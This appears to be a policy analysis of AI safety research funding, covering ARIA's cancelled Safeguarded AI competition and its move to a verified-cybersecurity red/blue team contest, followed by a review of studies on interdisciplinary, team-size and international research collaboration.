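ARIA planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to a single UK-based non-profit for the machine learning part. It barred companies and universities from hosting the work because it did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. They could help create an affiliated non-profit, but it needed its own board and legal structure.

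ARIA was strict because it thought successful research would produce capabilities that others could misuse. The new organisation had to have world-class cybersecurity and a board whose only mission was to ensure that decisions about releasing its models and code served humanity. Applicants could write up to ten pages about the research and up to forty about the organisation. They had to explain, for instance, how they would stop future profits from changing the organisation's mission and make its non-profit status hard to undo.

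Applicants also had to show that other funders had promised at least £3.6 million, a fifth of ARIA's grant, if the bid won. People from abroad could apply if they were willing to move to the UK. The grant would have run from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027, so a new organisation would have had two years to hire staff, secure its systems and produce results.

An application like this is expensive to write, so in April 2025 ARIA had offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to prepare their proposals over three and a half months. These teams could discuss their ideas at least twice with Dalrymple and Yoshua Bengio, then the programme's scientific director. Other teams could still enter the main competition, but had to prepare at their own expense. ARIA warned everyone that it might "fund zero teams" if none was convincing enough.

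### Stopping the competition

The deadline was 1 October 2025, but ARIA never chose a winner. Dalrymple explained why in an interview published that November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations. Dalrymple thought many of the capabilities the programme needed would soon arrive anyway, so a separate team to develop them would be much less valuable.

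Close to the deadline, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that they would probably select nobody. The chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not known this was possible but quickly agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved the decision on a call.

ARIA had seen the risk earlier. In its call for proposals, it asked applicants to measure what existing tools could do and to predict how their results would improve over two years, taking into account general progress in AI. Anyone who expected that progress to provide most of the improvement had little reason to fund a new organisation.

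Events since then partly support Dalrymple's forecast. In November 2026, The Indian Express's *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* reported that DeepMind researchers had used AI to prove key security properties of the messaging app's encryption in four weeks. A company had therefore developed the ability to write proofs about important software without ARIA's £18 million. But an encryption protocol has precise rules, whereas the original plan also needed models of power grids and supply chains, where much is uncertain. Swarat Chaudhuri, a research scientist at DeepMind, said the method was still a long way from covering all the world's software.

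The forecast also dealt only with the dangerous capability, but the £18 million was meant to pay for both that capability and an organisation that could be trusted with it. If AI companies develop the capability first, it will belong to the kind of organisation that ARIA had barred because it doubted their governance. ARIA could reasonably have concluded that a small British non-profit would have little effect on what these companies did, but Dalrymple didn't make that argument in the interview.

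### The thesis of May 2026

Ammann later took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. In May 2026 ARIA published a new thesis for the programme, moving the £18 million to the theory and software tools. The tools are now mainly for AI agents, which will work on proofs in parallel and in far greater numbers than people could. People will concentrate on the safety requirements and assumptions, because a proof gives no protection if the requirement it proves is wrong.

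In the first thesis, ARIA also hoped that successful demonstrations would build political agreement that powerful AI should be used only behind a gatekeeper. It now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. It also says that progress in AI has disproved its earlier hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. If anyone can obtain such a model, a gatekeeper gives no protection from people who use the model without one. ARIA therefore decided to concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, which brings the programme closer to what AISI calls systemic AI safety.

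The change affected every other part of the programme. ARIA dropped the planned second phase of the applications work, though the existing teams could finish their projects and a few might get extensions. The software teams lost the organisation that was to approve their requirements and maintain their code, and ARIA now lists long-term maintenance of the tools as an open question. The sociotechnical teams lost the organisation whose release decisions they were to test. By contrast, AISI could cancel one of its sixty alignment grants with little effect on most of the other teams.

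### Attackers, defenders and a matching service

ARIA opened a £20 million cybersecurity competition on 20 May 2026. Engineers have long been able to prove that a program meets its specification, but the work was too slow for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, covered 9,300 lines of code and took about 27 person-years. AI can search for proofs much faster, and a small checking program can confirm a proof whether a person or an AI found it.

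ARIA's examples of suitable targets include remote server login software that attackers could not break into by sending it malicious data. Another is a system that would limit an AI agent to the files and tools it has permission to use, even if an attacker had taken control of the agent.

ARIA planned to fund three to six defending "blue" teams, at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one attacking "red" team, at £2 million to £3 million. The teams work in eight-week cycles. The blue teams spend six weeks building and proving their software while the red team watches and prepares. The red team then attacks for a week, and in the last week the blue teams study the results and agree a new target with ARIA. No organisation can be on both sides. The attacks are necessary because a specification may leave out a way into the real system, and the proof will not reveal the omission.

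The red team gives ARIA an independent check on the results, but only after ARIA has awarded the money. The red team may find a hole in a blue team's login software, but its role does not include deciding whether login software was worth funding.

A blue team needs skills in security, software engineering, mathematical proof and AI, and few organisations have all four. ARIA therefore set up an optional online matching service, where applicants can describe their expertise, say what kind of partner they want and look for others to contact. None of ARIA's six selection criteria awards points for collaboration as such, whereas CIFAR gave 10% of the score for a multidisciplinary team. ARIA lets applicants judge whether they need partners, so a single company with all the skills is at no disadvantage.

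The first round closed on 1 July 2026. ARIA planned to tell applicants the outcome by the end of that month and for work to start on 1 September. But on 3 December, ARIA had not named the teams and said it would announce them "in the coming months". According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, applicants in the second round were due to hear on 30 November, and ARIA may decide to fund nobody in a given round.

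Later applicants will have less time for their projects. ARIA wanted projects to last 10 to 15 months and to finish by the end of November 2027. It first expected to review late applications about once a month but now reviews them every quarter. A team that gets a decision at the end of February 2027 would have at most nine months to work.

### The price of changing course quickly

Without the cancellation, ARIA might have committed £18 million to developing capabilities that its director expected companies to produce anyway. It had set aside £1 million for the teams preparing proposals, about 6% of the amount it could then use elsewhere. ARIA also publicly explained the decision and identified the people who made it. By contrast, AISI has given no reason for the missing second round of the Alignment Project.

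Applicants bore part of the burden of the cancellation. Teams without preparation money had to plan an organisation, write 30 to 50 pages, secure promises of £3.6 million and, ideally, persuade future staff to commit themselves. The warning about "zero teams" covered the risk that they might not be good enough, but not the risk that ARIA might decide, near the deadline, that nobody needed to do the job. A late cancellation would be hardest on people starting a new organisation, who may have no employer to pay them while they write. ARIA has since made applying much easier, with a limit of five pages for blue teams. It could also compensate serious applicants when it cancels a competition this late. Five teams sharing £1 million would have received £200,000 each, so paying another five at the same rate would have doubled the bill to £2 million, still far less than the grant.

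The lack of outside review is harder to defend. The UK AI Security Institute at least took outside advice before it chose the systemic grants. Dalrymple describes four people at ARIA taking part in the decision to cancel, and doesn't mention outside reviewers or Bengio. The person who had underestimated AI progress when designing the programme also decided how to correct for it. An outside reviewer might have agreed about the technology but asked what would happen to the plan for a trustworthy organisation.

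ARIA should also have sought an outside opinion on whether the move into cybersecurity was the best use of £20 million. Its main evidence that the new approach can work is an American military research programme in which formally verified software, including software on a helicopter, withstood determined attacks. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, was ARIA's incoming chief executive when Dalrymple first described the new direction. She knows the subject unusually well, but for that reason she is also more attached to it than an outsider would be.

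A director's mistake does more damage in a programme like this than in a collection of separate grants, because every team depends on the same plan. Safeguarded AI therefore needs the power to change course more than the Alignment Project does, and it needs more criticism of the director's forecasts. ARIA could get both by asking two or three outside experts to respond within a week to any proposal to cancel a major part of a programme, and by publishing their advice with its decision. In 2025 that would have added a week to a competition that had been open for three months.

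## Does work across disciplines produce better research?

Several of the funders described so far encourage researchers to work across disciplines, such as CIFAR with its 10% weight for multidisciplinary teams. These funders expect a mixed team to do some things better than a team from one field. The largest studies of this question cover science as a whole and measure citations, papers and grants.

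### Measuring the distance between fields

A chemical engineer has more to learn when working with an anthropologist than with a civil engineer. Counting disciplines gives the same result for both pairs, so researchers have developed measures of how different the fields are.

Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, used a measure that starts from a paper's list of references. It sorts the references into 244 subject categories and calculates

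1 − Σ sᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of references in field i, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity between fields i and j, from 0 for unrelated fields to 1 for the same field. The similarity depends on how often other papers cite the two fields together. The sum covers every pairing, including each field with itself.

Suppose a paper takes half its references from each of two fields. Pairing each field with itself adds 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 to the sum. If the similarity between the fields is 0.9, pairing them with each other adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the score is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. If the similarity is 0.1, the score rises to 0.45. The table uses the same invented similarities.

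| References | Similarity of the two fields | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All in one field | – | 0 |
| Half in each of two close fields | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 90% in one field, 10% in a distant one | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Half in each of two distant fields | 0.1 | 0.45 |

In their own worked example, Leahey and colleagues count each pair of different fields only once, which gives somewhat higher scores.

A high score means that a paper cites distant fields, but its authors may not have understood them. The score also depends on the paper's citations rather than its authors' disciplines, so one well-read person working alone can get a high score, and five people from different departments can get a low one if they cite a single literature.

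### More citations, fewer papers

The most cited papers tend to add a little unfamiliar material to a lot of familiar material. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) examined which journals were cited together in 17.9 million papers. It compared how often each pair of journals appeared with how often the pair appeared in a randomly shuffled network, where every paper kept the same number of citations. In 1980, for example, authors cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* with *Experientia* far more often than chance would predict, but with *Life Sciences* far less often.

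Uzzi and colleagues then classified each paper by whether its typical pair of journals was more conventional than that of most papers, and by whether at least a tenth of its pairs were rarer than expected by chance. The table gives the percentage of papers from 1990 to 2000 that became "hits", meaning they were among the 5% most cited within eight years.

| | With unusual pairs | Without unusual pairs |
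|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional overall | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional overall | 5.33% | 2.05% |

An economist who adds one idea about incentives to a mostly standard machine learning paper fits the most successful pattern better than a team that draws equally on six literatures. Combinations that cross disciplines are also not necessarily unusual. In the 1990s, only 40.1% of journal pairs from different disciplines occurred less often than chance would predict. A funder that awards points to teams with two departments may therefore be paying for a combination that is already common.

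Mixing distant fields also seems to slow researchers down. Leahey and colleagues studied about 32,000 articles by 854 scientists at 52 American research centres that work with industry. A scientist at the 80th percentile for interdisciplinary work published 24 papers, compared with 26 for one at the 20th percentile, but received 297 citations, compared with 253.

The estimate of 44 extra citations holds the number of papers constant, but scientists who do more interdisciplinary work publish less. When Leahey and colleagues included the citations lost this way, the total effect on citations was slightly negative. Interdisciplinary papers also varied more in how often they were cited. Among 647 scientists who had written several papers of each kind, the standard deviation was 30.4 citations for the more interdisciplinary papers and 24.2 for the others.

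The distance between fields affected scientists' output more than the number of fields did. Scientists who cited many fields published more papers, unless those fields were far apart. Those who wrote separate papers in separate fields also published more. The loss of output was smaller for people who had worked together before and for those in areas where mixing fields is common, such as the life sciences.

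Leahey (2017), in *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity*, attributes most of the lost productivity to the early stages, when researchers plan and carry out the work. Peer review seems to matter less. Across 711 articles in two journals, more interdisciplinary papers did not spend longer under review. The direct evidence for early difficulties is weaker, since it comes from a survey about 68 papers in which differences in communication were borderline statistically significant.

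If collaboration is hardest in its early stages, the length of a grant matters. The Systemic AI Safety Grants lasted a year, and a lawyer and a computer scientist new to each other could spend much of that time learning each other's terms. CIFAR's two-year sociotechnical grants fit the evidence better.

### Are small teams more original?

Adding a discipline usually means adding a person, and scientific teams have been growing for decades. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. By then, papers with more than one author received 2.1 times as many citations as single-author papers, and self-citation accounted for only a small part of the gap.

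Larger teams may produce less original work. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They found that large teams tended to develop recent, popular ideas, while small teams drew on older, less popular ones and more often disrupted their fields. The version published in *Nature* in 2019 used 65 million works, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), which applies the finding to telescope access. *Maintaining the Heterogeneity in the Organization of Software Engineering Research* (2026) applies it to software, citing REST, an influential design for large networked systems that came mostly from Roy Fielding and his adviser.

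Wu, Wang and Evans's conclusion depends on how they measured disruption. They assumed that a new paper has displaced earlier work if later papers cite it without citing its references. Their index is (F − B) / (F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F is 10, B is 5 and R is 5, the index is 5/20, or 0.25.

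Suppose the paper had reported the same research but listed twenty more references. Some later papers would cite one of these as well as the paper itself, so F might fall to 7 and B rise to 8. R would also grow, perhaps to 25. The index would then drop to −1/40, or −0.025.

Larger teams cite more references, which lowers their scores on the disruption index. Huang and Xie (2026) tested this effect on 47 million papers in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. When they randomly deleted references until teams of every size had lists of similar length, the pattern reversed and larger teams scored as more disruptive. They also proposed a new measure that compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. On this measure, the average score rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

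Huang and Xie checked the new measure against 1,469 papers that had won prizes or other recognition. It ranked a Nobel Prize paper above a randomly chosen ordinary paper 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the old index. But other things being equal, the new measure rises with a paper's own citations, and prize-winning papers are heavily cited, so this result is less convincing than it looks. Larger teams also receive more citations, so their scores on the new measure may partly reflect citation counts.

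Huang and Xie describe an association and don't claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive. They also cite Petersen and colleagues, who found that the small-team advantage largely disappeared after controlling for references and citations. Funders therefore have little reason to prefer small teams for their originality, and not much more reason to prefer large ones.

### Winning grants

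In Australia, interdisciplinary proposals are less likely to win funding. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) covers all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014.

Applicants to the programme choose from 1,238 research codes and give a percentage to each one they choose. The codes form a tree, with related subjects on neighbouring branches. This allowed Bromham and colleagues to use a measure from biology, where the variety of species in an area depends partly on how distantly the species are related. A project that combines biology and art scores higher than one that combines biochemistry and genetics.

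According to the fitted curve, a proposal in a single field had about a 20.5% chance of success, compared with about 14.7% for one with the highest possible score for mixing fields. The gap remained after accounting for the main research field and the type of university. Larger teams did not explain the gap, since proposals with more investigators did slightly better and the number of investigators was almost unrelated to the mix of fields.

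Bromham and colleagues leave open why interdisciplinary proposals are less likely to be funded. Bammer suggests in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?* that reviewers from one discipline may be badly placed to judge how a project combines several. Another possible explanation is that interdisciplinary proposals are weaker on average.

British data on researchers' long-term prospects are more encouraging. Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021), in *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding*, used records of 44,419 grants from the UK's research councils between 2006 and 2018. Each council covers different subjects, so they counted anyone funded by at least two councils as interdisciplinary. They matched 709 of these researchers with 709 who were funded by only one council but had similar records up to 2010, including grants, publications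 and citations.

From 2011 to 2018, the interdisciplinary researchers won an average of 0.23 more grants each, and their grants ranked 3.35 percentile points higher in value. Yet in a separate comparison of 958 pairs, the interdisciplinary researchers received fewer citations in the first five years after publication. Leahey and colleagues counted citations over a longer period for most papers, so slower recognition could explain part of the difference between the studies. The studies also measured different things, since a person can win money from two councils for two separate lines of work.

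The Australian and British results can both be right, because researchers who submit more proposals can win more grants even if each proposal is less likely to succeed. Ten proposals with a 15% chance each yield 1.5 grants on average, while seven with a 20% chance each yield 1.4. Researchers who can apply to two councils have more opportunities to submit proposals, but Sun and colleagues had no data on rejected proposals and could not test this explanation.

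Their study also includes only people who won grants. Others may have given up earlier, and if many did, those who remained may be unusually able, and their success would be a poor guide to what a newcomer can expect. *Slow convergence* (Berkes, Marion and colleagues, 2024) identified career obstacles to interdisciplinary work in biomedicine in a study of 154,021 researchers. Fini reports in *Our study shows multidisciplinarity is a risky career move* that the better interdisciplinary scientists perform, the more their colleagues penalise them.

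### Why citations are a poor guide for a safety funder

None of these studies assigned collaborators or subjects at random. Good researchers and promising ideas may attract partners from other fields more easily, so the resulting papers could do well even if the mix of fields contributed nothing.

Leahey and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing papers by the same scientist. A scientist's more interdisciplinary papers received more citations than their other papers, which lasting differences in ability between scientists cannot explain, though better ideas in those papers still could. Sun and colleagues matched researchers on their records, but records do not measure ambition or a talent for explaining work to people outside their field.

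Even if work across disciplines were proven to affect citations, a safety funder still wouldn't know whether it reduces risk. The funder wants expected risk reduction, which is how much a project would lower the chance or size of a harm, weighted by how likely the project is to succeed. A citation means only that another researcher found a paper worth mentioning. It is not evidence that a developer changed a model or that a hospital stopped using an unsafe one.

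A widely cited paper can increase risk, for example by showing how to defeat a model's safeguards. Research can also reduce risk without being cited, as when a team finds a dangerous flaw and reports it privately. The Canadian tool for spotting fake evidence could prevent wrongful verdicts even if no judge cites a paper about it.

The greater variation in the results of interdisciplinary work may appeal more to a safety funder than to a scientist who needs to publish steadily. One alignment method that works could protect many systems, so a funder with sixty grants can accept more failures in return for a better chance of finding one. But this assumes the failures are harmless. If developers trust a flawed safety test, people may be worse off than if nobody had invented it.

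### The divide between AI safety and AI ethics

Researchers who want to prevent harm from AI often work in separate groups. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied the separation between AI safety and AI ethics. They associate AI safety with the control of advanced systems and with existential risk, while AI ethics deals more with fairness, accountability and present harms. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped who had written with whom.

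Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either the AI safety or the AI ethics community. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author could be connected through shared co-authors in five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random.

They also conclude that a few people connect the two communities, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But when the community labels are shuffled, the figure is still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people in the network have a great many co-authors, and it has little to do with the divide. The communities also overlap more than the 83.1% suggests. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the sample, 51% had used keywords from both safety and ethics.

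Roytburg and Miller trace the separation partly to two disagreements. Some critics of AI safety argue that concern about future catastrophes takes money and attention away from people AI already harms. From an engineering point of view, calls for justice can be too general to guide changes to a model. If these disagreements are the main obstacle, a funder will achieve little by introducing the two groups to each other, because they want different things from the research.

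Giving researchers from different disciplines a shared task might work better. Roytburg and Miller suggest tests in which a model must resist jailbreaks while treating different groups fairly. They also propose conference tracks only for papers co-written by technical and social scientists and reviewed by both.

The study measured the separation but did not test whether mixed papers were better or more useful, so a funder cannot conclude from its figures that more collaboration would make AI safer.

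The network also provides little information about the newcomers whom the Alignment Project wanted to attract. It leaves out authors with only one paper in the sample, who make up 78% of the total, and the sample excludes preprints and company reports. AISI could learn more from its own grants by checking how many of the sixty teams included someone new to alignment, and how many of those people were still working on it two years after the funding ended.

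### Assigning partners at random

A funder could test the value of mixed teams by assigning partners at random. After choosing its projects in the usual way, it would ask which teams were willing to take on another researcher. Half of the willing teams, picked at random, would get someone from a distant field, and the rest would get someone from their own field on the same pay. Every team would gain one person, so any difference between the two groups would come from the new discipline, not the extra staff.

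The funder should draw lots after the review because of what happened in Australia. If it paired people before they applied, reviewers might mark the mixed teams down, and the trial would measure the reviewers' preferences as well as the quality of the research. The funder would also have to count every team in its assigned group, even if the partnership broke down. Otherwise only the successful partnerships would be counted, and mixing fields would look better than it was.

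Assessors who did not know which teams combined disciplines could judge the results after two or three years. They could check whether a developer, regulator or public service had used the work, and whether it had survived an independent attempt to break it, much as ARIA's red team attacks its blue teams' software. If the funder also recorded citations, it could test whether citations predict practical use.

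A one-year trial might capture most of the drawbacks of mixing fields and little of the benefit, because Leahey and colleagues found that the drawbacks were smaller among people who had worked together before. People paired by lottery may also get on less well than people who chose each other, so the trial would measure the value of arranged partnerships, which may be lower than that of partnerships that form by themselves.

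The biggest obstacle to a trial is the number of projects it would need. Suppose that 30% of ordinary projects produce something that others use. With thirty projects in each group, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect only if mixing fields raised that figure to about 65%. It would need about 360 projects in each group, or 720 in total, to detect a rise to 40% just as reliably. That is about twelve times as many as the Alignment Project funded, so several funders would have to pool their results over several rounds.

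A funder could more easily test whether a matching service helps people write stronger applications, before paying for one. It could offer a random half of its applicants an introduction to someone in another field, then compare how many in each half are shortlisted. With 800 applicants and a usual shortlisting rate of 13%, it could reliably detect a rise to about 20%. The result would depend on reviewers' preferences and wouldn't show whether the research reduced risk.

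## Does working across countries or with companies produce better research?

The effect of distance is a separate question from the effect of mixing disciplines, since two statisticians on the same project may live on different continents and a lawyer and a computer scientist may work on the same corridor. The effect of having a company on the team is also a separate question. The Systemic AI Safety Grants funded both international partnerships and partnerships with companies, including Oxford's project with two institutions in Montreal and King's College London's with two companies.

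### Why international papers attract more citations

Narin and colleagues found in 1991 that papers with authors in more than one country received about twice as many citations as single-country papers, according to Wagner, Whetsell and Mukherjee (2018) in *International Research Collaboration*. The share of papers with authors in more than one country grew from 10% in 1990 to 25% in 2011.

Part of the advantage comes from who collaborates. Prominent researchers are more likely than others to have partners abroad, and their papers would attract attention anyway. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 2015 and 2018, American life scientists who had written with colleagues in China published an average of 5.9 papers a year in their field's main database, compared with 3.0 for those whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries.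 This is probably because productive Americans attracted more partners, including Chinese ones, rather than because a Chinese co-author doubled their output.

*Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) used the careers of 26,876 leading Brazilian researchers to test whether collaborators make people productive or productive people attract collaborators. The data fitted the second explanation considerably better. The difference was clearest in fields organised around laboratories and research groups, and the first explanation did not fit better in any field. But these researchers were already prominent, and a newcomer to AI safety with few contacts might gain much more from one good partner.

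International papers may also simply reach more people. If an author has 50 colleagues at home who follow their work, and each has a one in ten chance of citing a given paper, the paper will get about five citations. A co-author abroad with another 50 such colleagues would raise that to about ten. Wagner and colleagues think this audience effect almost certainly occurs.

Citations gained this way would be a distortion for most research funders, but a safety funder might find them useful, because a method for controlling AI systems reduces risk only if developers adopt it. Most leading developers are outside Britain, and a co-author in California could bring the method to engineers who would otherwise have ignored it.

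### Less novel, and a little less disruptive

Wagner and colleagues expected international teams to be more inventive. They assessed the novelty of about 850,000 papers from 2005 using Uzzi and colleagues' measure of unusual journal pairs.

Wagner and colleagues found that papers involving more countries were slightly less likely to be novel, the reverse of what they had expected. About 35% of the papers were novel. Among papers in the same field with the same numbers of authors and references, each additional country lowered the odds of novelty by about 5%, which would reduce a 35% chance to just under 34%. Results from a second database and from four earlier years were consistent with this. In the social sciences, papers with more countries were more conventional but not clearly less novel.

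Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, looked at distance instead of borders. They used 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents to compare teams in one city with teams spread over two or more, so a team split between Oxford and London counts as remote. They scored each team's work with the disruption index described in the last section.

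As the distance between team members rose from zero to more than 600 kilometres, the share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from 28% to 22%, and the share of patents fell from 67% to 55%. Most of this gap came from differences between the teams. When Lin and colleagues compared work by the same people and adjusted for factors such as field, period and team size, 20.4% of papers by teams in one city were disruptive, compared with 19.5% of those by remote teams. If each of the Alignment Project's sixty grants produced one paper, that difference would amount to about half a disruptive paper.

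Even the remaining gap may be partly an artefact of the disruption index. The index falls as a paper's reference list gets longer, as Huang and Xie showed, and Lin and colleagues don't list the number of references among their controls. But they found a similar pattern when they looked for papers that introduced new scientific concepts, so the index probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Their findings on who does what within a team are more useful to a funder. Lin and colleagues collected 89,575 statements of authors' contributions from four journals. Among scientists who had worked in both single-city and remote teams, 63% helped to conceive the research in single-city teams and 51% in remote ones. Their share of the experimental work hardly changed. Two authors with similar citation records were about equally likely to develop an idea together in either kind of team. In remote teams,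 though, the likelihood fell as the gap between their records grew, from 33% to 23% for the widest gaps.

Distance may not be the cause, since a scientist who needs only a measurement or a piece of code can get it from someone far away. Still, the pattern should worry a funder that limits spending abroad. A systemic grant could send £60,000 to a foreign partner, which would pay for roughly one early-career researcher, and these researchers contribute least to the ideas in a remote team. AISI required the senior co-lead abroad to make a major intellectual contribution, but did not require this of the junior researcher, who might spend the most time on the project.

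### How distance uses up a project's time

In *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, Cummings and Kiesler (2007) studied 491 NSF-funded research collaborations. They recorded how the researchers coordinated, for example by dividing up responsibilities and passing on knowledge, and what the projects achieved in new knowledge, new tools and the training of students. Projects with more universities achieved less and did less to coordinate, although they needed coordination more. Using a statistical analysis, Cummings and Kiesler attributed these projects' weaker results to the lower level of coordination. Poor results could also have reduced coordination, because people may stop holding meetings once a project is going badly.

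Collaborating across countries adds work from the start. If a British and a Canadian university planned a twelve-month project on deceptive AI systems, they would first have to agree on intellectual property and overheads, and each might want its own ethics approval with its own consent forms. Cummings (2010) lists these among the institutional differences that could make a collaboration harder, along with teaching calendars, PhD funding, and the journals that count towards promotion.

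Once work starts, the partners lose the short conversations that colleagues in one office have. The British team may use "deception" for any false statement and the Canadian team only for a deliberate one. Colleagues in one office would probably notice this within days, but distant partners may find out only after both teams have labelled a thousand model outputs and the labels don't match. A question sent from Montreal late in the afternoon waits until morning in Britain. Each team also has its own students and deadlines, and neither can see when the other has fallen behind.

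Some of this overhead is much the same for any size of grant, so it takes up a larger share of small ones. If the contract takes two months to sign, a twelve-month grant loses about 17% of its time, whereas one of NSF's four-year Synergy Projects would lose about 4%. If everyone then spends half a day a week on extra calls and written explanations, that takes up a tenth of their working time, or £15,000 on a £200,000 grant with £150,000 of salaries.

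The number of relationships to manage grows faster than the number of partners. Two institutions have one relationship, three have three and four have six. Horizon Europe's usual minimum of three organisations may therefore be manageable in a large project but a poor idea in a small one.

Cummings and Kiesler studied collaborations between universities, whether or not they crossed a border, so their finding also applies to the three systemic projects that link British universities with each other. Video calls have become routine since the collaborations they studied, and may have made some of the work between universities easier. A funder could also help by paying for partners to spend the first two weeks in one place, when they are choosing the question and agreeing on terms. That would fit Lin and colleagues' finding about ideas and distance better than spreading the same travel money over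 the year.

### When politics breaks up a collaboration

A sudden political change can separate researchers who would otherwise have kept working together, which gives better evidence of collaboration's effects than comparing people who chose different partners. One such change began in the United States in August 2018, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds American medical research, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign support. That November, the Department of Justice launched the China Initiative against economic espionage, and it later prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese funding and positions.

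Jia and colleagues compared American life scientists who had collaborated with China to those who had collaborated only with other countries, before and after the investigations. Citation counts fell in both groups because recent papers have had less time to collect citations, but they fell further among scientists with Chinese partners. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic.

*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-authors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2024) studied the Chinese side of the same relationships by comparing Chinese researchers who had worked heavily with Americans and not with Europeans to those who had done the opposite. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracked American scientists' grants and choice of topics.

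| Study | Researchers with the affected ties | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 American life scientists with Chinese co-authors | 78,086 with other foreign co-authors | 2.1% fewer papers, 10.1% fewer citations |
| Aghion and colleagues | Chinese researchers with American co-authors | Chinese researchers with European co-authors | 13% fewer citations, about 12% fewer papers in top journals |
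| Li and colleagues | 6,926 American scientists with Chinese co-authors | 13,685 with other foreign co-authors | 17.5% less federal funding a year |

These figures don't isolate the value of a collaborator, because the Americans also lost grant money, and Li and colleagues found that many moved to new topics, where scientists tend to receive fewer citations at first. Twelve scientists interviewed by Jia and colleagues described less NIH funding, fewer students and collaborators from China, and a reluctance to start new projects with Chinese colleagues.

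Some of the lost citations may also reflect a smaller Chinese audience for American papers rather than worse research. According to the South China Morning Post, *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that Chinese researchers cited American science much less as tensions rose, while Americans cited Chinese work as much as before.

The Chinese results are somewhat easier to interpret, because those researchers depended less on American grants. Aghion and colleagues also found that the Chinese researchers' later co-authors had weaker records, so these co-authors had not fully replaced the Americans. But the China Initiative may also have influenced the comparison group. Geng, Wu and Chen looked at 29 countries from 2016 to 2022 and found that it affected China's collaboration with some other advanced economies too. The 13% estimate is too low if those ties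 also weakened, and may be too high if Chinese researchers turned to Europe instead.

Together, the studies make it likely that breaking up established partnerships harms research, but they don't show that a new partnership brings an equal gain. A £200,000 grant that brings two strangers together for a year creates a very different partnership from one that has produced papers for a decade, and a funder should not expect the grant to raise citations by 10%.

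They are more relevant to how governments carry out security checks. By July 2021, universities had disclosed NIH investigations of 214 scientists, but the decline in citations appeared across a group of 35,140. In a 2021 survey that Aghion and colleagues cite, 16% of American scientists who had recently done research involving China had cut short or suspended a collaboration there. Most of them gave the China Initiative as a reason. Vague or frightening rules can deter many more researchers than a government investigates. A funder that tells applicants before they apply which partners and subjects are acceptable would lose fewer harmless projects.

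### What rival states could safely share

The European Union excludes Chinese organisations from most digital research, whatever the project is about. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger of working with a rival depends on the subject. It considers four risks: joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal national secrets, or give a partner an opening for sabotage. The table combines the first two.

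| Area | Could it make AI more capable? | Could it reveal secrets? | Could a partner do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems or computing power | Usually not, though some methods reveal new properties of a model | Yes, for example about chips or the security of data centres | Yes, by hiding a way to cheat the check |
| Protocols: shared rules and good practice | Very little | Little, if the parties avoid sensitive topics | Not directly, but states may push rules that favour them |
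| Infrastructure: shared software and computers | Yes, because the same tools serve other research | Yes, if it builds on national systems | Yes, through tampering or misuse |
| Evaluations: tests of what models can do | Yes, if the partners share ways to get the best performance from a model | Yes for cyber-attacks or weapons, much less for bias | Little for shared test questions, more for joint testing |

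Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas. One protocol they suggest is a common definition of an "AI incident", which would let countries compare their records of things going wrong. One of their verification examples is a way to confirm how much computing power a developer used to train a model, which would let two rivals check compliance with a treaty without learning how to build a better model. They suggest developing the verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find mistakes, so that a hidden flaw is harder to plant.

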